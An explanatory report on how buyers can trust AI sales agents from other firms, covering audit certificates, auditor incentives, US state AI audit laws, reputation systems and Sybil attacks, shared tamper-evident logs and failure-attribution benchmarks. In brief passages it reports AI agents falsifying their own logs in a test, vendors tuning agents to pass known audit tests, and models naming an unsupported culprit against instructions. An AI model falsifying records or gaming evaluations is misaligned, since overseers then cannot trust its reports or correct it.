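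If a supplier changes an agent's model, an audit's behavioural tests may no longer be valid, but its findings on the supplier's complaint procedures probably still hold. A certificate should therefore name the model version, instructions and tools it covers, and list the changes that suspend it. Attestation could then help the buyer check that the supplier is running the audited version.

Repeating the whole audit after every small edit would be wasteful. The auditor could rerun a fixed set of tests after a change in wording, and repeat the audit in full when the model changes or the agent gains a new power, such as signing contracts. But a vendor that learns the fixed tests can tune its agent to pass them, so the auditor needs to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

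### What a certificate is worth

A certificate's value depends on which agents apply as well as on how good the audit is. Suppose an audit passes 95% of sound agents, meaning those that meet the standard, and 30% of unsound ones. If 900 of 1,000 applicants are sound, 855 sound agents and 30 unsound ones pass, so 96.6% of certified agents are sound (855 ÷ 885). If only 500 are sound, 475 sound agents and 150 unsound ones pass, and the share falls to 76% (475 ÷ 625).

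In general, if p is the share of applicants that are sound, and the audit passes a share s of sound agents and u of unsound ones, the share of certified agents that are sound is

sp ÷ (sp + u(1 − p)).

A stricter audit helps most when more of the applicants are unsound. If the audit passed only 10% of unsound agents, the share of certified agents that are sound would rise from 96.6% to 98.8% in the better group and from 76% to 90% in the weaker one.

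On the earlier figures for the server purchase, paying $18,400 in advance was worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below 8%, and paying a 25% deposit only if it was below about 26%. We assume for simplicity that orders from unsound agents always fail and orders from sound ones never do. A certificate from the better group then leaves a 3.4% risk of failure, which is low enough for advance payment. The same certificate from the weaker group leaves a 24% risk, which is too high for advance payment and only just low enough for the deposit. Neither figure includes the risk that the supplier has no servers.

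The certificate also becomes less reliable over time. If the vendor updates its agents every month, and each update makes 2% of the sound ones unsound, about 78% of the agents that were sound at certification will still be sound after a year (0.98¹²). In the better group, the share of certified agents that are sound would fall from 96.6% to about 76%, unless updates also repaired some of the unsound ones. All these rates are invented, and a buyer will rarely know the real ones, but it can at least ask the certifier how many applicants fail.

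### Who applies for certificates and who sells them

Firms choose whether to apply for certification, and those with unsound agents may be the most likely to do so. With the pass rates above, certified agents are less likely to be sound than agents in the market as a whole if unsound agents are more than about 3.2 times as likely to apply as sound ones (0.95 ÷ 0.30). Suppose 90% of agents in the market are sound, but unsound ones are five times as likely to apply. Then 85% of certified agents would be sound, and a buyer would do better to choose at random from the whole market.

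Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011) found something similar among websites. It compared trust seals with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of other sites. Edelman blamed issuers for granting seals without much checking. Sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was harder to get, were slightly safer than average.

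The same selection could happen with agents if certificates are cheap, checks are light and customers don't ask what a certificate is based on. The effect would probably differ in size, however. TRUSTe's seal covered privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor mostly measured other harms, so the study partly judged the seal by something it did not promise. Business buyers can also ask for the audit report, which few website visitors would do.

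AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, involves much more checking than TRUSTe's seal did. It combines a review of the vendor's controls with adversarial tests of the agent, which the vendor must repeat at least every quarter. The standard comes from AIUC, a startup that also provides insurance for agents. The vendor pays for certification because it hopes to win customers. The audit firm earns a fee and wants the vendor to hire it again next year. AIUC benefits as the standard spreads, since certified vendors are natural customers for its insurance.

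The insurance gives AIUC a reason to want strict tests, because paying claims on bad agents is expensive. That reason applies only to insured losses, and a vendor's policy may not cover a customer who receives the wrong memory. The most useful evidence about AIUC-1 would be a comparison, like Edelman's, of how often certified and uncertified agents fail in use.

### Who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the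 researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients may skew results, and that better incentives can prevent much of this. It doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough, because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once. An agent's behaviour is also harder to measure than smoke, because a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a vague answer about stock was misleading. Gujarat's plants also answered to a regulator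 that could punish them for polluting, and sales agents generally don't have one.

A marketplace could still copy most of the design. It could assign auditors at random, charge every seller the same fee and retest a fifth of the agents that pass. If an auditor passed 200 agents and ten should have failed, accurate retests of 40 chosen at random would catch at least one of the ten about 90% of the time. But the operator earns commission from sellers, so it has a reason to check their agents less strictly.

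AI companies normally hire their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, pointed out this conflict of interest. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

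### What the law required by late 2026

Illinois and California passed laws on external AI audits in 2026, but neither state's general audit law requires a supplier to have its sales agent audited.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest model developers | Law; the duty to have an annual audit starts in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | People who audit AI for compliance with state law | Law; compulsory registration starts in 2029 |
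| California SB 813 | The state agency, and auditors that want its designation | Law; audits remain voluntary |
| White House accord | Nobody, legally | Voluntary commitment by six companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, legally | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI |

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but had not required annual audits. The Illinois audit requirement applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

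The auditor checks whether such a company has met the act's requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure. Since the company writes its own framework, it could pass by keeping to a weak one. The auditor is allowed to see all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions, but the company can require the auditor to read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

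The act forbids the company and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a covered company, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

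Even if perfectly enforced, the act would do little for the engineering firm. It might cover the developer of the model that both agents run on, but it addresses only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The supplier, the agent vendor and the marketplace have no duties under it unless they also train very large models.

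*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the Illinois act relies on a profession that does not exist. California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, are an attempt to create one. From 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term includes only audits of the controls needed to comply with state law, so auditing a sales agent for a purely commercial certificate may not require registration.

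Registered auditors may not assess their own work, or assign staff who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one while working on the audit. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting these standards. Registration isn't a state endorsement, but auditors must print their registration number on their advertisements, and some customers may mistake the number for one.

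SB 813 lets the state designate particularly expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) states that developers and deployers need not hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version would have created a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. That would have made certificates more valuable to every developer, including those with unsound systems.

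Newsom ordered the state to prepare for both laws sooner. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* now gives 1 May 2027 as the deadline for the criteria for verification organisations. It gives two different deadlines for the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027, and still lists January 2029 as the start of compulsory registration.

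In July, DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois act as the only American AI law that required third-party audits. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that California has since passed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits. That law is narrow, but it places the audit duty on the organisation that runs the chatbot, which is closer to what a buyer of servers would need from a supplier.

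### Pledges and proposals

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the Associated Press (2026) calls it an agreement to "self-police". A company would face no legal penalty under the accord if it appointed an auditor that wouldn't challenge it, or appointed none at all.

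Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could observe training and internal use, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. This would give them better access but would not necessarily make them independent. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, had to accept OpenAI's right to redact. For evaluators to be independent, their terms need to settle who appoints them, who can dismiss them and what they may publish.

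In November, California's expert panel recommended stronger rules that would require large developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would license the auditors, who would give regulators their unredacted findings. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would bring the system closer to the Gujarat trial. The recommendations are not binding, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out, and would need new legislation. A federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", would also have the government license auditors, but large developers would still hire them.

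All these proposals target the companies that build the most powerful models. The buyer has to get its evidence about the sales agent by contract. Before paying $18,400 in advance, the buyer could require the supplier to provide the latest audit report, confirm which version of the agent it covers and give notice before the vendor changes the model.

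## Judging an agent by its past conduct

An audit describes how a sales agent behaved under examination. The buyer can also ask how the supplier's earlier customers fared, and a reputation system collects and shares the answers. Parties rate each other after a transaction, and the combined ratings help others decide whether to deal with them (Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd, 2007). This also gives sellers a reason to behave well.

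A reputation system has to tie conduct to a lasting identity, collect reports of that conduct, combine them into something buyers can use, and make the result affect later dealings. Even collecting honest reports is difficult. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (2002) reports that Resnick and colleagues found ratings on the auction site eBay were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also closely correlated, which suggests that people returned praise and retaliated against criticism. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) mentions an eBay seller who, after a mix-up, sent a customer more than the purchase price and asked him not to post a negative comment.

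A marketplace can discourage retaliatory ratings by hiding each side's rating until both have submitted one. It can also use its own records of delivery dates and refunds, so it depends less on what customers choose to report.

### Counting good and bad dealings

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn a count of past dealings into an estimate of how the next one will go. A seller with s good dealings and f bad ones gets the score

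(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2).

The method starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each dealing then makes some rates more plausible than others. The result is a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate is. The score is the average of this distribution. A seller with 98 good dealings and 2 bad ones scores 99 ÷ 102, or 0.97, while a newcomer scores 0.5.

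The score alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A seller with 32 good dealings and no bad ones also scores 0.97 (33 ÷ 34), but its true success rate is less certain: the standard deviation of the estimate is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the seller with 100 dealings. A marketplace should therefore show the numbers of good and bad dealings as well as the score.

A rating can be partly good and partly bad, so a late delivery might count as 0.7 of a good dealing and 0.3 of a bad one. Jøsang and Ismail also reduce the weight of old ratings by multiplying the previous totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new rating.

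One of their examples is a seller with 25 good dealings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the seller's final score is 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score falls below 0.5 after seven bad dealings and ends at about 0.14. The drawback is that even a perfect seller cannot score above about 0.92, because the system counts the equivalent of at most ten dealings.

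### Weighting reports by the reporter's standing

In its simplest form, the beta method counts a stranger's report as much as a long-standing customer's. EigenTrust gives more weight to reports from participants who themselves have a high standing. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where some participants were distributing fake files. In a marketplace whose agents buy from one another, it would work as follows:

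1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
2. It divides each result by the total, so that the weights it gives to others add up to 1. An agent therefore can't gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. The system calculates each agent's standing by adding up the weights it receives, each multiplied by the standing of the agent that gave it.
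4. It repeats step 3 with the new standings until they stop changing.

At each round, the system also reserves a share a of all standing for a pre-trusted set, which the operator chooses in advance. The new standing of agent i is

(1 − a)(c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + …) + apᵢ,

where cⱼᵢ is the weight that agent j gives to i, tⱼ is j's current standing, and pᵢ is i's part of the reserved share. Suppose agents A, B and C have given these weights:

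| Agent giving the weight | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a is 0.2, A is the only pre-trusted agent, and A starts with all the standing, then after one round A has 0.2, B has 0.6 and C has 0.2. After two rounds they have 0.6, 0.12 and 0.28, and eventually they settle at 0.49, 0.29 and 0.22. B and C each receive a total weight of 0.75, but B finishes higher because all of its weight comes from A, which has the highest standing.

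The pre-trusted set limits what colluders can gain by praising each other. Suppose agents D and E join, rate only each other and receive no ratings from anyone else, and all five agents start with equal standing. Without a pre-trusted set, D and E keep 40% of the total standing forever. With A pre-trusted, they lose a fifth of their standing each round and hold less than 5% of the total after ten rounds.

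But D might also deal honestly with B for a while. If B then moves a tenth of its weight from C to D, the colluders end up with about 11% of all standing, because they pass whatever they receive back and forth between themselves. If the operator mistakenly put D in the pre-trusted set, the system would support the colluders. EigenTrust therefore still depends on someone judging whom to trust at the start.

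Kamvar and colleagues tested the method in simulations. When 40% of participants colluded and supplied only fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without the method and about 10% with it. About half of that 10% would have occurred anyway, because honest participants made mistakes 5% of the time.

The results were worse when the colluders disguised themselves. In a network where 20 of 73 participants colluded, fakes reached 28% of downloads when the colluders supplied genuine files half the time. Colluders were more effective still when some supplied only genuine files and used their standing to promote others that supplied only fakes. This group spread about 5,000 fakes for every 500 genuine files, twice as many as colluders who each supplied a mixture.

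This division of labour exploits EigenTrust's assumption that participants who deal honestly also report honestly. The assumption is doubtful because a seller of good servers may not give fair opinions of other sellers, which is also why trust doesn't pass along a chain. A hardware market would also be harder for EigenTrust than the simulations were, because people usually recognise a fake file as soon as they open it, but a buyer may not discover faulty memory for months. EigenTrust's scores are also relative, so the agent with the highest score may only be the best of a bad group.

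### Many identities with one owner

Colluders may all be one party posing as many, which is called a Sybil attack. Douceur proves in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

He considers how a system might manage without an authority. It could require each newcomer to solve a computing puzzle within a time limit, on the assumption that one computer can't solve two in that time. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can use the same computer for any number of identities.

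Vouching has a similar weakness. If a system accepts anyone that five existing members vouch for, an attacker who controls five identities can create as many more as it likes.

Agents make the attack easier, because one person can run hundreds of them and each can write a different, plausible review. A marketplace operator can act as the authority by checking which company is behind each account. It can also make false ratings expensive. Suppose it accepts ratings only for paid orders and charges a 2% commission. If every rating counts equally, two colluding accounts can produce 100 good ratings from $1 orders for $2 in commission. If the operator weights ratings by order value, faking $500,000 of trade costs $10,000, even if the accounts pass the same money back and forth and ship no goods.

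*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments in open agent markets, is designed to limit the influence of false identities instead of detecting them. Honest agents extend a limited amount of trust to the attacker's part of the network, and the attacker can't increase it by adding more identities there. The attacker can still win over an honest agent, as D did in the example above.

### Abandoning a bad name

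An agent may be able to escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name, even if it can't create a good one. Under the beta method, a seller with 2 good dealings and 8 bad ones scores 0.25, but the same seller scores 0.5 under a new name.

Friedman and Resnick analyse how changing names affects cooperation, using a repeated game in which players meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. If players must keep their names, they can all sustain cooperation because later partners will punish anyone who cheats. A cheater who can freely take a new name avoids this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

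Players could deter cheating by all refusing to cooperate after a single instance of it, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players sometimes make mistakes and the population is large, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers, including honest ones, accept poor treatment until they have built a record, so a player who abandons a name must go through that treatment again.

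Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured something like these dues in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*. An established dealer sold matched lots of old postcards under his own name and under new ones, and buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more for lots under the established name. On an $18,400 order, a similar difference would cost a new supplier about $1,500.

An entry fee would have the same effect without the poor treatment, but it would exclude sellers who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also suggest an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given marketplace or community. It would prevent a fresh start without revealing the person's real name. For agents, the issuer would have to give one identifier to each deployer, because a firm can start as many agents as it wants.

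### When future business is worth less than cheating

Some sellers earn a good reputation so that they can later use it to cheat buyers. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built through honest sales and by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before completing the purchase.

A reputation deters cheating only as far as the seller values the business it would lose. Suppose a supplier earns $200 on each deal and has a discount factor of 0.95. This means it values profit from the next deal at 95% of the same profit now, because it has to wait and trade might end in the meantime. Its future business is then worth

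200 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 200 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = $3,800.

If cheating once brings in an extra $10,000, the supplier gains by cheating even if nobody ever buys from it again. Honesty would be more profitable only if the discount factor were above about 0.98 (10,000 ÷ 10,200).

These figures also suggest that the deposit in the server purchase is too large. A supplier that keeps the $4,600 and ships nothing gives up its $200 profit on the order, so it gains $4,400, which is more than $3,800. Concern for its reputation would be enough to deter the supplier only if the deposit were below $4,000.

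Even that limit is too generous, since a seller rarely loses all its business after one bad report. If the seller with 98 good dealings and 2 bad ones cheats once more, its score falls only from 0.97 to 0.96. Weighting dealings by value helps here as well. If the earlier orders were for $400 each, a failed $18,400 order counts as 46 bad dealings, and the score falls to 0.67. If the supplier can return under a new name, it loses only the cost of starting again as a newcomer, perhaps $1,500.

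*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents without assets could use their reputation as collateral, which would be damaged if they defaulted. This would give a lender little protection against a large default. The lender can't sell the reputation to recover its money, and an agent that is about to stop trading has no further use for it. A buyer whose order is worth more than the supplier's future business needs other protection, such as payment on delivery or a deposit that the supplier would forfeit.

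### Whose reputation it should be

A sales agent's ratings, like audit results, may describe an older version of the agent. New instructions can matter as much as a new model. An agent that described servers accurately may start to exaggerate when the supplier tells it to sell more support contracts.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, its model or software version and its permitted tasks, along with evidence of past behaviour. A marketplace could then keep a separate record for each version and carry over only part of the previous version's record. Suppose it carries over 20% of a record of 98 good dealings and 2 bad ones. The new version starts with 19.6 good and 0.4 bad, which gives a score of 0.94. If five of its first ten dealings go wrong, the score drops to 0.80. If the marketplace had kept the whole record, the score would still be 0.93,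 and buyers would have little warning.

As with repeat audits, the right share depends on how much has changed. The vendor would like to keep good records and discard bad ones, so the marketplace should set the rule in advance.

It seems best to keep separate reputation records for the supplier and its agent. If only the agent had a record, a supplier could retire an agent with a bad one and launch another. If only the supplier had a record, customers couldn't tell that its new agent makes more mistakes than the old one. Shipping, refunds and honoured warranties depend mostly on the supplier, so they belong in its record and should stay there when it changes agents. Accurate descriptions and correct quotations depend more on the agent, so the marketplace should record them by agent version.

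Pooling some of the agent's record across suppliers would also help. If the same vendor provides sales agents to 50 suppliers, and each has completed only four orders, a buyer can learn little from one supplier's record but more about the vendor's software from all 200 orders. However, the suppliers may give their agents different instructions, so the pooled result may not predict how one supplier's agent will behave.

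Reputation also depends on the task. Xu gives the example of an agent that is good at reviewing code but poor at creative writing. Similarly, a sales agent's record with standard servers is weak evidence of how well it would negotiate a three-year support contract.

### Open registries in practice

The largest public attempt to provide reputations for unknown agents is ERC-8004, whose registries launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Customers can post a numerical score for an agent and choose how to label what it measures. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the system's use on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May 2026, by which time ERC-8004 had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

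| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged for coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose displayed reputation those reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
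| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On Ethereum, a few hundred batch transactions created almost half of the registered agents, and 1% of the digital wallets that own agents held 58.5% of them. False reviewers were common on all three blockchains. Most reviewers on Ethereum were suspect, but they affected only about a quarter of the rated agents there, while suspect reviewers on Base affected nearly all rated agents on that blockchain.

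The design makes ratings easy to manipulate. It forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. One customer may score uptime and another the share of successful tasks, so an average of their scores may have no clear meaning. *AgentValve*, citing the same research, notes that one top score is enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, a plausible threshold for trusting it. Reviewers can attach proof of payment, but over 98% of ratings have neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. A cautious buyer could ignore those ratings, but fewer than 2% would remain.

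An owner can also sell an agent's identity. The registry then clears the old payment address, but the ratings stay with the identity. Someone checking the agent's ratings might therefore see a long, genuine record that a different company earned. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blockchain can preserve reputation records but can't determine whether an agent's reasoning was correct.

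These figures cover the first few months of a system that anyone could join cheaply, so they don't show how ratings would work in a marketplace that checks its members. The registry for independent checks of agents' work was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the standard's proposers and recommended changes, so later versions may be harder to manipulate.

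MIT's NANDA project has focused more on helping agents find one another. Its proposed index points to files called AgentFacts, which describe what an agent can do and where to reach it, and can include signed statements from others. A buyer would still have to decide whether the signers are independent of the agent and well informed. NANDA could make records easier to find, but like ERC-8004, it would need protection against false identities and friendly reviewers.

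### How language-model agents respond to reputations

Accurate records are useful only if agents act on them sensibly. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether they do in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Agents took turns deciding how much of their money to give to another agent, which received twice the amount, so giving made the group richer but the donor poorer. Before deciding, each donor saw how the recipient had recently treated others. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents could learn from their strategies.

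Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated far more than groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cooperated more than groups running GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. Results also varied between runs of the same model. The same reputation information can therefore support cooperation among some agents but have little effect among others, so a marketplace would have to test it with the agents its members use.

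The three models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the fact that they differed. The experiment was easier than a real market. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and what they learned about each other was true. Nobody could post a false rating, buy a good reputation or return under a new name. A harder test would give purchasing agents a mixture of honest and planted ratings, then measure how much more or less money they lost than agents following a simple rule, such as ignoring every rating that lacks proof of payment.

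## Keeping records that show what happened across organisations

Other buyers can learn from a bad rating that an order went wrong, but not why. Attribution means working out which agents and principals caused an outcome. Inside one firm, an engineer can follow an order from the first instruction to the payment. But the server purchase runs through several companies' systems, and each company logs only its own part.

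The logs may also be hard to match. The buyer might record the order as PO-1187 in local time and the supplier as sale 40332 in universal time, so anyone comparing the logs has to guess which entries correspond. The buyer can't see what the sales agent's stock tool returned. The vendor can, but it may be reluctant to share this because the supplier is its customer. Whichever firm caused the loss also has a reason to edit its log before showing it to anyone.

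### Building a shared record

The firms don't need a common database. They can keep their own logs and make them hard to change unnoticed:

1. The marketplace gives the purchase a transaction identifier, and every participant attaches it to each message, tool call and payment in its log.
2. Each participant signs its own entries. Whoever receives a message also signs a receipt, and so can't later deny receiving it.
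3. Each participant links its entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. Every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an edit breaks the chain at that point.
4. Every hour, the marketplace combines the hashes of all new entries into a single hash, and every participant keeps a signed copy.

A reply that contains the hash of the message it answers must have been written after that message, whatever the two firms' clocks showed.

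Nguyen and Husain built the third step into their test federation. Each entry in their log records the agent that made the request, the model that acted, the time, the tool, and a hash of what the agent sent to the tool. Deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain too. But a firm that holds its own signing key could rewrite an entry and recompute everything after it, or cut off the end of the log. The fourth step prevents this for entries already covered by an hourly hash, because other firms hold copies of the hash that would no longer match.

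The hourly hash comes from a structure called a Merkle tree. With four entries, the marketplace hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes them in pairs and hashes the two results together:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the supplier provides the entry, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The buyer recomputes the root and compares the result with its signed copy. The proof contains two hashes, and each doubling of the number of entries adds one more. For a million entries, it needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), or 640 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes. Public logs of web certificates use the same structure. The buyer and supplier should also compare their copies of the root, since a dishonest marketplace could give them different roots.

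A signature on the offer "512 GB" proves that someone with the supplier's key committed to that statement, not that the servers have that much memory. A firm can sign a false entry, and the tree can't reveal an event that nobody logged. The shared record is therefore most reliable for messages between firms, which both sides have signed, and least reliable for what happened inside each firm. Software separate from the agents should write the internal entries, because agents can falsify their own logs, as some did in OpenAI's July test.

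### Reconstructing the disputed purchase

Suppose the buyer's agent asks for two servers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, but the ones that arrive have 256. The buyer notices 45 days after the order, when its engineers install them, and the firms then compare their logs.

| Time | Buyer's log | Marketplace's log | Log of the supplier and its vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Requests two servers, "512 GB in each" | Delivers the request | Receives the request |
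| 10:03 | No entry | No entry | Sales agent queries the stock system; the answer is missing |
| 10:04 | Receives the offer "2 servers, 512 GB, $18,400" | Delivers the offer | Sends the offer |
| 10:06 | Checks the price against the limit and orders | Records the order and payment | Accepts the order |

The hashes of the request and the offer match in all three logs, so nobody altered either message on the way. The sales agent received the words "in each" and left them out of its offer. The buyer's agent checked the price but not the memory.

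The tool result from 10:03 is missing because the vendor deletes tool results after 30 days. If the stock system returned "512 GB in total", the sales agent left out "in total" and the vendor's software made the error. If it returned "512 GB per server", the supplier's data was wrong and the agent passed it on. Both explanations fit the surviving logs equally well. If the supplier still has a backup of its stock list, the firms could check whether the old entry matches a hash of the deleted answer, which might settle the question. Otherwise, they can't determine the cause.

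An AI model asked to investigate a failure may name a culprit even when the records cannot identify one, and a detailed log can make that unsupported accusation look well founded. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built pairs of failed runs in which the fault began in different places but the visible records were identical. They told five models to answer that the evidence was insufficient in such cases. When the records were detailed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Asking the models to rule out alternative origins first cut the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but made no difference to the other two.

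### Experiments on finding the faulty agent and step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models find the cause of a failure when the records contain it. The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems for their benchmark, Who&When. They defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and if a run had several, they chose the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

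GPT-4o then searched the logs for the same errors. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when it read one step after another. When it read the whole log, it found the right step less often than random guessing would. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero. The methods did better on the whole collection than on single cases, and all of them correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures. A vendor could use such results to decide which agent to repair first, even if the results are too unreliable to settle one customer's complaint.

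Later methods do much better. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. On the same 184 failures, their best version identified the responsible agent 72.3% of the time and the decisive step 52.7% of the time. With the same underlying model, the best of the three 2025 methods identified the step 31.5% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from following the links between steps. These links matter because the agent that produces the wrong final output may not be the one that made the decisive error, as *CoLFA* (2026) found in another collection of failures.

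Scores on some newer benchmarks are higher but harder to interpret. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on a model's internal signals to find the faulty step. It found that step in 91.4% of test cases from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the original benchmark, but in only 45.4% and 33.3% of cases in the original's two parts. For the higher score, they trained it on other cases from Who&When Pro, where researchers had inserted the errors deliberately.

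Inserted errors can leave traces that reveal the faulty step without any diagnosis. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple word-based classifier that read each step alone picked the faulty one in 95% to 100% of cases from two of the systems in Who&When Pro. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on those cases scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. They did not test *ReCast*, so its score may reflect real diagnosis, but a firm should give more weight to results on natural failures. Even on natural failures, a method should beat a rule that ignores the content. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that always guessing the last step can score well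 if errors usually occur there.

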